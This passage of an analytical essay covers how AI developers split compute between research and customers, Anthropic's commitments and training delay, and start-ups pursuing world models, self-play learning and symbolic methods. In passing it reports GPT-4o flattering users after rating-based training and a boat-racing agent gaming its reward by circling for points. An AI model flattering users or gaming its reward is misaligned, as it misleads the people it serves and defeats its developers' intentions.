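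### Customers and researchers compete for chips

A chip can't serve a customer and run an experiment at the same time. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Rao, describes how the same compute can be used to develop models, speed up internal work or serve customers. In the Podcast Digest summary, Rao, who spends 30–40% of his working time on compute, says Anthropic will not let the compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if this makes it harder to serve customers. The summary's writer infers that this is why Anthropic limits how much customers can use Claude.

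Using chips to serve customers slows research in the short run. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that halved its research compute would find better methods 73% as fast (0.5^0.45), assuming its researchers kept working at the same speed.

Over a year or two, selling products can instead increase the compute available for research. In 2025 Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on compute for customers and received $4.5 billion from them, or about $1.67 for each dollar spent. It could spend the difference on research if it could find more chips. At OpenAI, research took more than half of all compute in 2024 and about half in 2025, but total compute quadrupled in 2025, so research had about twice as much compute that year as the whole company had in 2024.

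A developer can't simply move chips to research if a partner controls them, as may be the case when customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that sales through these partners used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. These sales also leave less money for research, because Anthropic reportedly gives the partners about half of its gross profit on them.

Outsiders know little about how developers' division of compute between research and customers has changed since 2025. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and has released its first figures. Safety work took about 6% of its research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This figure covers only one week, and it is a share of research compute, so it doesn't show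 how much compute went to customers.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of what a full disclosure of compute use might look like. Their hypothetical developer uses 64% of its compute for research on more capable models and 19% for customers, with the rest going to safety research, filters against misuse and idle time. They propose slowing AI development by moving chips from capabilities research to customers and safety, and estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

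That proposal complicates the usual argument for selling products. A company that sells more can afford more research later, but its researchers can't use the chips that customers are using today. Whether a large business speeds up or slows down AI depends partly on how the company uses the next chips it buys.

### What developers learn from release

Even if companies made no money from their models, they would have a reason to release them, because they can't predict everything that millions of people will try. Before releasing GPT-3, OpenAI worried that people would use it for political disinformation. In 2022, after watching how people used it, the company reported other problems, including spam for dubious medical products and users who acted out racist fantasies. Its researchers could then work on abuses they had underestimated.

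Releasing a model can also expose its faults. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. It had done well in the company's standard tests, and users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Public complaints made the fault obvious, and the company withdrew the update within days.

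The episode also shows a risk of learning from customers. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had probably made the flattery worse. Ratings are useful evidence of what users want, but people often like answers that are bad for them, so a company that trains directly on ratings can mistake approval for quality.

A company can learn some of the same things without selling anything. In a summary of Anthropic's figures, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026) reports that about 30,000 Claude agents were working at the same time on one of the company's internal platforms in August 2026. Automated monitors covered all the agents' actions, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. Monitoring that many agents should reveal plenty of mistakes, especially in programming and research. Internal use reveals much less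 about how criminals, lonely teenagers or hospital managers will use a model.

Companies also learn too late from releasing a model when the first serious failure would be a disaster. They can withdraw a flattering chatbot after a few days, but they can't undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with a model's help. The argument for learning through release is therefore good for ordinary faults, but it gets weaker as models become capable of more harm.

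### Whether products crowd out research

Critics of commercial AI fear that work on next month's product will displace research that might take five years. OpenAI seemed to confirm this fear in early December 2025, when Sam Altman told employees that the company was in a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3 to excellent reviews. According to The Wall Street Journal, Altman wanted staff to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better at adapting to individual users.

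However, the projects Altman postponed were mainly other products, including advertising and agents for shopping and health. The memo is good evidence that competition can redirect a company within days, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cut fundamental research to improve ChatGPT.

In early 2026 the Financial Times reported more direct complaints from some OpenAI employees, who said the company was favouring its main language models over longer-term and more experimental work. The newspaper linked this to several departures. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that all research and training together took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, unless the balance had changed or Chen was defining foundational research very broadly.

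OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026, so the push on ChatGPT had not stopped it from developing better base models. But ChatGPT runs on those models, so their improvement doesn't address the concern of a researcher who wanted compute for a design that nobody could have put in ChatGPT that year.

Commercial demand can also lead to useful research. Anthropic sells coding agents to other companies, and the same agents help its own researchers run experiments. Customers would presumably pay for a model that learned a job over six months as an employee does, so the market doesn't discourage work on continual learning itself. But customers pay for results, and a manager can more easily defend choosing a probable gain in coding this spring over a possible breakthrough in 2029.

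### Competition and Anthropic's delay

A company that depends on sales has to stay ahead of its rivals, which gives it a reason to move faster than it thinks is safe. Anthropic's share-offering document is an unusually clear example. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. In the amended version, Anthropic adds that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Its safety policy treats meeting that definition as a reason for extra precautions.

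A defender of the strategy can reply that a cautious company has little influence if it can't afford frontier models. They can add that if Anthropic stopped, its customers would buy from competitors, who would continue at the same speed. This reply has some merit, but every competitor can make the same argument, and a company that always accepts it will never slow down.

Anthropic's ownership partly protects it from this pressure. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. Ordinary investors therefore can't easily force Anthropic to release a model. But they can still decline to buy its shares, and customers can stop paying.

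In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow frontier development. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision.

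Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $107 million a day on compute, or $4.5 billion in six weeks. Delaying a training run doesn't waste that money, because customers and smaller experiments can use the chips, and it might even increase revenue for a while. The pause on releases more clearly hurts the business, because Anthropic gives up the sales a new model would have brought and competitors can use the time to win its customers.

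The delay is too small to show that Anthropic can escape the race. Smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. But the delay does show that a company dependent on sales can sometimes hold something back. The pause on releases will be a better test if it lasts long enough for a rival to offer a clearly superior model.

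### Commitments that outlast a method

A company that sells language models signs contracts, hires staff and sets investors' expectations around them. If that approach turns out to be wrong, switching to another may be very expensive. By the November filing, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nearly all of it was for compute and infrastructure.

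Rijo reports that the commitments run over about two decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, they would come to $45 billion a year, only a little more than Anthropic's current rate of spending on compute. But the payments may be uneven, and the company will almost certainly sign more contracts. Tully examined seven of the largest deals in the first version of the filing, worth $630 billion in total, and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

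Suppliers have also taken on some of the risk. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that the chip company Broadcom is backing one of Anthropic's purchases. If AI companies' revenue fell short of expectations, their suppliers and lenders would have a strong interest in keeping the existing business going.

These contracts are mostly for compute, though, not for transformers. A new design that ran well on the same chips would make the contracts more valuable, and a company could switch its researchers to that design within months. The contracts would harm the company most if the missing discovery were a way to learn with far less compute, or needed a different kind of chip. Even then, cheaper AI might attract enough new customers to fill the data centres.

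A company may find it harder to give up its product than its chips. Customers won't pay for a new design while it is still worse than a well-tuned language model. The company has to keep improving the old model to pay its bills, which gives the new design more to catch up with. A manager could postpone the switch every year for reasons that seem sensible each time.

### How the case depends on the claim about scaling

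If compute alone is enough to advance AI, selling products is close to an ideal strategy for a company without a rich parent company. Nearly every dollar of profit can buy progress, and management mainly has to decide how many chips to reserve for training. The strategy also produces the most dangerous race, because the company with the most customers could afford the best model. It would become less effective once the leading developers were using most of the world's chips, because extra revenue would then mostly help one company outbid another for them.

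Selling products to pay for research makes just as much sense if steady improvement of current models is enough, and customers then help with the research as well as paying for it. Developers have to find and fix thousands of small faults, and people who use a model every day are good at finding them. Companies can put improvements such as a better data mixture or a more reliable coding agent into products within months, so work that pleases customers often also advances the company's long-term goal.

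If AI still needs a fundamental discovery, whether the research needs product revenue depends on what it takes to make that discovery. A small team might need only modest compute for the first experiments. A grant or a patient investor could then pay for them, and large computing clusters would matter mainly afterwards. OpenAI or Anthropic could still benefit, since either could test a published idea at a scale its inventors couldn't afford. If the discovery shows its value only in large experiments, or if automated researchers will make it, revenue from language models may be the most realistic way to pay for the search.

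But the revenue helps fundamental research only if a company spends some of it on work that won't improve its products soon. The published accounts don't show how much OpenAI or Anthropic spends on such work, because their research totals include both tuning the next release and trying a new learning rule. Anthropic has estimated the share of its research compute that goes to safety. A similar figure for projects outside the language-model method, published every year, would be much better evidence that sales are paying for fundamental research than any increase in total research spending.

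## Companies betting on other designs before they have a product

Several researchers who think AI still needs a new discovery have left large AI developers and raised money to look for it before selling a product. Their approaches have little in common. AMI Labs trains models to predict how a scene will change without predicting every pixel. Ineffable Intelligence wants to build a system that learns everything from its own experience. Safe Superintelligence is pursuing an idea about generalisation that it keeps secret. Unreasonable Labs combines language models with older, rule-based methods.

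### AMI Labs: predicting without pixels

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. According to Fortune (2025), the company aims to build world models that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan complex actions.

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A model that predicts pixels also has to predict details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), instead predicts a compressed description of the scene, called a representation. This is a long list of numbers that can omit the leaves but keep the path of a moving ball.

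The most detailed results come from Meta, where Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model on more than a million hours of video. LeCun was one of the authors. Training works like this:

1. A program cuts a video clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into representations.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, estimates the representations of the hidden patches.
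4. A second encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct representations.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the estimates closer to the correct values.

As a formula, the loss is:

loss = |P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)|

Here x is the clip with patches hidden, y is the complete clip and m marks where the hidden patches are. E is the first encoder, P the predictor and Ē the second encoder. The bars stand for the total difference between the two lists of numbers, counting only the hidden patches.

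If both encoders gave every video the same representation, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. It can't happen to a model that predicts pixels, because the correct output is determined by the video itself. To prevent collapse, the Meta team made the second encoder a slowly changing average of the first encoder's past parameters, which gradient descent never adjusts directly. Training therefore can't reduce the loss simply by moving the target towards the prediction. Collapse is still mathematically possible, but training with these precautions normally avoids it.

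V-JEPA 2 departs less from scaling than LeCun's remarks about language models might suggest. Its encoder and predictor are transformers, and much of its improvement over the previous version came from scaling. Using 11 times as many videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 percentage point, and roughly tripling the encoder to a billion parameters added another 1.5. Longer training and longer, higher-resolution clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points. JEPA counts as fundamental research by the definition used here because what the network learns to predict is new, but a company that adopted it would still want many chips to train it.

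### The robot tests

Training on videos taught the model how scenes change, but not how a robot's movements change them. The team therefore left the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with the arm's position, angle and grip recorded for each frame. The videos included failures as well as successes, and the training used no rewards or task descriptions.

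To give the robot a task, someone supplies a picture of the desired result. A planning program proposes 800 movements, and the predictor estimates the representation each would lead to. The program keeps the movements whose predicted representations are closest to that of the goal picture, proposes new ones similar to them, and runs this cycle ten times. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

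Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements. The table shows success rates over 20 trials of each task, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
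| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The figures are rough because there were so few trials. A system that succeeds in 16 of 20 trials could have a true success rate from about 56% to 94%. Details of the set-up must also have mattered a good deal, because the robot did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, even though the first task includes the second. Still, V-JEPA 2's advantage over Octo is too large and consistent to be luck.

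A second comparison tests LeCun's idea more directly. Cosmos, an Nvidia model trained on 20 million hours of video, generates video of what will happen. In one of the laboratories, it reached positions in 80% of trials and grasped a box in 20%, but never grasped a cup or placed either object. Cosmos took four minutes to plan one movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many possibilities. Each possibility therefore took about 150 times longer to evaluate with Cosmos. This is good evidence that leaving out the pixels makes planning faster, at least for simple movements.

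The tests provide much less evidence about planning over many steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one movement ahead. For tasks that involved placing an object, people supplied two extra pictures of intermediate stages, and the system switched to the next picture after a fixed number of movements. When the predictor looks further ahead, errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

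The results on sample efficiency are mixed. Sixty-two hours is very little practice for a robot that has to work in an unfamiliar room. But the model had already been trained on more than 11 times as many hours of video as a 15-year-old has been awake (about 90,000), and it could still grasp a box only a quarter of the time. The ratio of the model's data to a person's is far smaller here than it is for text, though an hour of video and an hour of life are not really equivalent.

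AMI hopes to go well beyond robot arms. Its long-term aim, according to Transformer, is to build models of cause and effect that also work for abstract goals, such as entering a new market, by breaking them into smaller and smaller steps. V-JEPA 2 offers no evidence on whether this would work. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's choice of what to predict but found current models still brittle. In September Michael Rabbat, a V-JEPA 2 researcher who is now AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

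### Ineffable Intelligence: learning without human data

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, goes further than AMI by trying to do without human examples. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, summarises Silver as arguing that language models can't reach superintelligence because they only recombine what people have written. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 have weakened that argument since Silver founded the company. Silver's alternative is to let agents act in simulated worlds and discover things nobody has written down.

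The best evidence that this can work is AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with only the rules of a game and a network with random parameters. Given a position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search program used those estimates to look several moves ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. AlphaZero played against itself, and training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

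AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same algorithm. In chess it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest specialised programs, without having seen any human games. This showed that a machine can surpass people without starting from human knowledge. But AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game. What it learned about chess was no help in Go, and as Transformer points out, only the learning method carries over.

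AlphaZero also needed a lot of data to learn. It played about 44 million games of chess against itself, whereas someone who plays ten games a day for 60 years plays about 220,000. A company could therefore build a system that learns without human data and still be no closer to one that learns from little data.

Games are an unusually easy case for this method. The rules are a perfect simulator, so the program can try any move and know what position results. A game takes seconds, costs almost nothing, and has a clear result. Self-play also means the program always has an opponent of the right strength. Even a beginner has successes to learn from, because one of the two players wins every game that isn't a draw.

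A hospital or a laboratory has none of these advantages. Nobody knows all the rules, experiments are slow, and people disagree about what counts as a good result. Ineffable's agents will also start without the knowledge that language models get from pretraining, so the company will need a substitute, perhaps a series of simulated worlds that gradually get harder.

Richard Sutton, who taught Silver as a doctoral student, shares his belief in learning from experience but doubts that simulators can provide enough of it. He has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their experience. Sequoia Capital summarises his "big world hypothesis" as the view that the world is massively more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. If Sutton is right, an agent that masters Ineffable's simulations will still have to do most of its learning outside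 them.

Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that three of the company's new senior staff worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. StarCraft is harder than chess and closer to real life, because players can't see everything and have to act continuously. But AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human games, so it did not learn from its own experience alone.

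Ineffable had no product and had published no major result by September 2026. An agent that learned an unfamiliar game in hours, or a useful skill outside any simulator, would support the company's method much more strongly than another win in a game with known rules.

### Safe Superintelligence: an undisclosed idea

Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is the hardest to judge. In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that people's ability to learn reliably proves a solution exists and suggests that current methods lack some principle of machine learning. He has opinions about what that principle is but would not discuss them, because companies no longer share all their ideas freely.

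The human example proves that fast, reliable learning is physically possible, but not that SSI has found out how to build it, and Sutskever was careful not to claim that it had. He said the company was investigating some promising ideas to see whether they were correct, and that it had made "quite good progress" over the previous year. He thought it would take 5 to 20 years to get a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman.

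Since outsiders can't examine the idea, they look for indirect signs. Patel mentioned that SSI's previous chief executive had left for Meta, which would be odd if the company were making many breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Meta had offered to buy SSI and he had refused, but the chief executive, his co-founder, had accepted the chance of near-term money. No one else from SSI had joined Meta. That explanation is reasonable, but one person's departure and the others' loyalty are weak evidence of whether the idea works.

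### Unreasonable Labs: language models with symbolic procedures

Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs wants to keep the language model and combine it with a symbolic program. Symbolic programs, which dominated AI research fifty years ago, reason precisely but fail when their rules don't cover a case. Cao hopes the language model can supply broad knowledge while the symbolic part maintains a graph of concepts that it can change after training. The company is marketing the combination to scientists as a way to generate hypotheses and design experiments, so it is closer to having a product than the other three.

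Its own demonstration, the butterfly-wing material, is weak evidence because an ordinary language model did something similar. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) provides a better test of the general idea. It describes a program with no neural network, built to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Guided by a small stock of built-in knowledge, it searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.3% of the public puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each, for a small fraction of a cent.

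The program scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard when combined with the neural system that had won the previous year, and Case and Danger conclude that the two do better together than either does alone. The contest limits entrants to modest hardware, so the result shows that symbolic search can supplement a neural system with little extra compute, but not that the largest models need it. The puzzles also suit symbolic programs, which are good at applying precise rules. Cao's claim that a changeable graph of concepts leads to new ideas in science is much more ambitious, and nobody has tested it convincingly.

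The approach also conflicts with Sutton's bitter lesson, since people have to design the symbolic part. A defender can answer that search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends.

### Investors in place of customers

A company without sales pays for research by selling shares. In April 2026 Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, the first major sale of shares, at a valuation of $5.1 billion including the new money, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Its investors therefore got about 22% of the company. AMI first sought about $586 million. In March it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), so its investors got about 23%.

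Investors can back such a company without thinking that it is likely to succeed. Suppose Ineffable would be worth $500 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If success came at once, investors would break even on average with about a 1% chance of it. If they had to wait ten years and wanted a return of 20% a year, they would need a chance of about 6%, or more if the company sold further shares in the meantime. The large sums therefore show that investors consider these designs worth trying, but don't show that they expect them to replace language models.

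Some investors have other reasons to invest. Nvidia put money into both AMI and Ineffable, and it sells chips whichever design wins. Google, whose own laboratory builds language models, invested in Ineffable, as did the British government's Sovereign AI Fund, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). In June Ineffable chose Google Cloud to run its work on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). Part of the investment will therefore return to Google and Nvidia as payment for computing. AMI's backers also include Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, reports that the state investment company Temasek is another.

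The next table compares the money each company has raised to Anthropic's compute spending, about $107 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. SSI's figure is the total Sutskever stated in November 2025.

| Company | Money raised | Time it would cover Anthropic's compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion by November 2025 | 28 days |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion in April 2026 | 10 days |
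| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion in March 2026 | 10 days |
| Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million in March 2026 | 3 hours |

Unlike revenue, this money doesn't keep coming in. If SSI had to make $3 billion last for the whole of Sutskever's forecast, it could spend $600 million a year over 5 years but only $150 million a year over 20. Investors may well provide more, but they will want some sign of progress first, and a company with a secret idea and no product has to find a way to show it.

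### How far a smaller budget goes

Sutskever argued to Patel that the gap between SSI and large companies is much smaller in research budgets than in funds raised. Large companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, employ engineers and salespeople for their products, and assign many of their researchers to product features. They must split what remains for research among several types of model and many separate projects, while SSI can put everything into a few ideas.

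He also doubted that proving an idea takes the largest computers. AlexNet used two graphics chips. He said no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he thought would equal about two of today's. He said more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when everyone uses the same method, but that SSI has enough to convince itself and others that its approach is correct.

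Patel objected that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, not counting the cost of serving customers. That was more than SSI had raised in total. He also pointed out that the transformer became standard only after researchers had tested it at larger and larger sizes, and asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which one was the next transformer.

Sutskever's argument is stronger against the first objection than total spending suggests. If SSI spent $1 billion a year on compute, it would at least match OpenAI's 2025 spending on new designs, provided OpenAI used no more than about an eighth of its research compute on them. That is quite possible, because the records of more open developers suggest that nearly all of companies' experiments are incremental. But the comparison gets worse for SSI every year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in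 2026, and if half of that goes to research, SSI's $1 billion would equal only 4% of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

Patel's second objection is harder to answer, because tests at modest scale can miss an idea that helps only at large scale. Original designs also need many experiments, as Kyutai's speech model did, so a company can quickly use up a focused budget if its first few ideas fail.

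World models may need their own period of scaling before they are useful. Oliver Cameron, who runs the start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Improving them takes large amounts of first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much harder to get than text. Some start-ups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

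World Labs, a rival of AMI, raised $1 billion in 2026 and agreed in September to join the chipmaker AMD. World Labs (2026) explained that moving faster required "scaling our efforts, scaling our reach, and getting closer to the hardware". The companies expect to complete the deal by the end of the year. The sale suggests that $1 billion doesn't meet a company's need for scale for very long, though one case doesn't show that independent research is impossible.

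### A direct route still ends in release

SSI originally planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, without releasing weaker products along the way. Sutskever told Patel that the main attraction was escaping the "rat race" of the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs.

He also said SSI might change the plan because the research could take a long time and because people can't properly imagine powerful AI until they see it working. Reading an essay about it, he argued, is no substitute for seeing the system itself. Patel added that engineers made aircraft and the Linux operating system safer mostly by using them, noticing failures and fixing them, and he saw no reason why superintelligence should be different.

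Sutskever largely agreed. He said that even with a straight shot he would release the system gradually, and that the only question was what to release first. Over the previous year he had come to care more about showing AI to the world early and in stages, which he said might affect SSI's plans.

Given his goal, he could hardly avoid this concession. He wants to build a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, which would have to learn each profession on the job, so release would be part of its education. SSI could only postpone contact with users. By the time of release, the system might be very capable, and SSI would have had less practice than its competitors at finding and correcting the faults that only users reveal.

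Having no users limits the other companies in different ways. Ineffable can give its system endless practice in simulated worlds, but it can't learn from them what people want from the system. AMI can learn from partners, and has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Neither has anything like the record of successes and complaints that OpenAI gets from ChatGPT. The lack of such a record matters more as a company moves from testing a learning principle to turning it into something reliable.

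### Systems that never learned from human text

Another worry, which former DeepMind scientist Adam Marblestone raised with the publication Transformer, is that a system that learns only from its own experience doesn't start with an approximation of human values. A language model picks one up by learning to predict a huge sample of human writing. The values in that writing average out to something fairly normal, which developers can adjust to make the model honest, helpful and harmless. Marblestone thinks the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first.

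In an early experiment at OpenAI, researchers trained agents to race boats in a video game that also gave points for hitting targets. Instead of finishing the race, the agents drove in circles collecting points, because the reward encouraged behavior the researchers didn't want. A person told to win a boat race would not make that mistake, and a language model probably would not either. A similar mistake would be far more serious in a system that managed a hospital or a power grid.

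This concern applies more strongly to Ineffable than to the other three companies. Unreasonable Labs keeps a language model in its system. A robot running V-JEPA 2 tries to reach the state shown in a picture someone gives it, so people can at least see the goal, though they might choose a bad one. AMI also says it will emphasize safety and reliability in its systems.

Language models may be losing some of their advantage as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, because rewards then shape more of their behaviour relative to human text. A language model can also learn to exploit a badly designed task. Marblestone's argument is therefore strongest for models that have had little training after pretraining, but even a heavily trained language model first learned what people usually mean.

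Sutskever suggested a possible reply to this worry when he told Patel that alignment may be difficult partly because models learn human values in a fragile way, which could itself be a case of unreliable generalisation. A system that generalised as well as people do might then be easier to align, whatever its design, though he admitted that nobody yet knows whether it would. Better generalisation would help a system understand what its developers intended, but it would not by itself make the system care about those intentions.

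### If language models get there first

Language models may reach these companies' goals before the new designs are ready. Sutskever's forecast, made in November 2025, spans 2030 to 2045, whereas Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years.

Language models might also help their developers find a better learning method for AI before a start-up does. Start-ups can use released models this way too, but the leading developers also have stronger unreleased models and many more chips for testing the results. Several of these developers are already looking beyond present methods. Google DeepMind and Microsoft are working on world models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures.

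A start-up that makes the discovery could also lose its lead quickly. Sutskever expects that when one company releases a human-like learner, others will see that something different is possible and try to work out how it was done. Companies with more compute could then scale up their own versions. Secrecy gives SSI some protection, but it also prevents other researchers from finding mistakes in the idea.

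Investors in a start-up that lost that race could still make money if a larger company bought the start-up for its researchers or its method, as Meta wanted to do with SSI. The founders would lose the freedom from product pressure that they had left their former companies to get. A new design could still reach the public in a product from one of those companies.

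## Recruiting researchers and deciding what they work on

A company's view of scaling largely determines whom it needs to hire. A company that expects steady improvement from scaling needs people who can run huge training jobs, write good tasks for reinforcement learning, and serve models cheaply. One that thinks progress depends on a new discovery needs people with unusual ideas.

Meta has committed an unusually large number of engineers to writing tasks for AI models. In May 2026 it assigned about 3,000 engineers, including 70% of its new graduates, to this work full-time (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*). A good task has to be at the right level for the model and resemble real work. The start-up Mechanize pays software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects each of them to make about one good task a week, or roughly $8,000 a task.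 At that pace, Meta's engineers would make about 150,000 tasks a year.

Kan and colleagues quote Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, giving the argument behind such a plan. He said in 2025 that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work without further improvement if companies had enough of the right data. Anyone who believes this should prefer to have 3,000 people writing tasks rather than looking for a replacement for the transformer.

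### Dividing the effort

Few companies are certain enough to put everything into one kind of work. A small model shows how a belief can turn into a split. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Suppose a company puts a share s of its effort into scaling and the rest into exploratory work. Both have diminishing returns, so four times the effort brings only twice the result:

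total value = √s + v√(1 − s)

Here v is how valuable the company thinks exploratory work is compared with the same amount of scaling work. At the best split, moving a researcher in either direction would gain nothing, which happens when exploratory work gets v²/(1 + v²) of the effort. If v is 0.5, exploratory work gets 20% of the effort and scaling work gets 80%. If v is 1, each gets half.

| Value of exploratory work compared with scaling | Best split, scaling to exploratory | Loss from doing only scaling | Loss from an even split |
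|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 94 to 6 | 3% | 14% |
| Half | 80 to 20 | 11% | 5% |
| Equal | 50 to 50 | 29% | None |
| Double | 20 to 80 | 55% | 5% |

Even a manager who is fairly sceptical about new designs should therefore fund some work on them, because the first exploratory projects produce more value than the last scaling projects. A small company may also have good reason to choose differently from large ones. If the rest of the industry puts 95% of its effort into scaling, one more exploratory researcher adds about 2.2 times as much to the field as one more scaling researcher, even when v is a half.

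The model is least realistic for very small efforts. The square-root formula implies that even a tiny amount of exploratory work is well worth doing. But some ideas help only at large scale, and the company may learn nothing from a project that has a tenth of the compute it needs. In that case it is better to support fewer ideas and give each one enough resources.

Demis Hassabis has described Google DeepMind's effort as half scaling and half innovation, which in this model would mean that he considers the two equally valuable. But he was speaking informally in the podcast that Versolexis transcribed, where he said "you can think of" the effort this way and gave no figures for staff or compute. He also uses "innovation" broadly. He told Big Technology that scaling up current methods "also involves innovation", and mentioned "blue sky ideas for new architectures" separately.

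If half of DeepMind's innovation is incremental improvement, exploratory work gets only a quarter of the effort, and the implied v falls from 1 to about 0.58. Hassabis's estimate of even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing is a probability, not the share of his researchers who are looking for those ideas.

### What pay can buy

In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, a Meta executive, told employees that $100 million was some recruits' total compensation, not a signing bonus. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* also cites a report in Wired that the $100 million was the first year's pay in larger multi-year deals. The largest reported offer was $1.5 billion over at least six years to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, though Meta disputed the figure, according to Fortune (2025).

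Such sums seem less absurd compared with what companies spend on chips. If the report was accurate, Tulloch's offer came to at most $250 million a year. Meta expected to spend $66–72 billion in 2025, with data centres and AI hiring driving the increase, according to Gizmodo. The pay would be justified if one person's decisions made that spending 0.4% more productive. This holds whichever camp is right, since a company can waste as much money on a badly planned training run as on a bad idea. But it is hard to know in advance which researchers will make that much difference.

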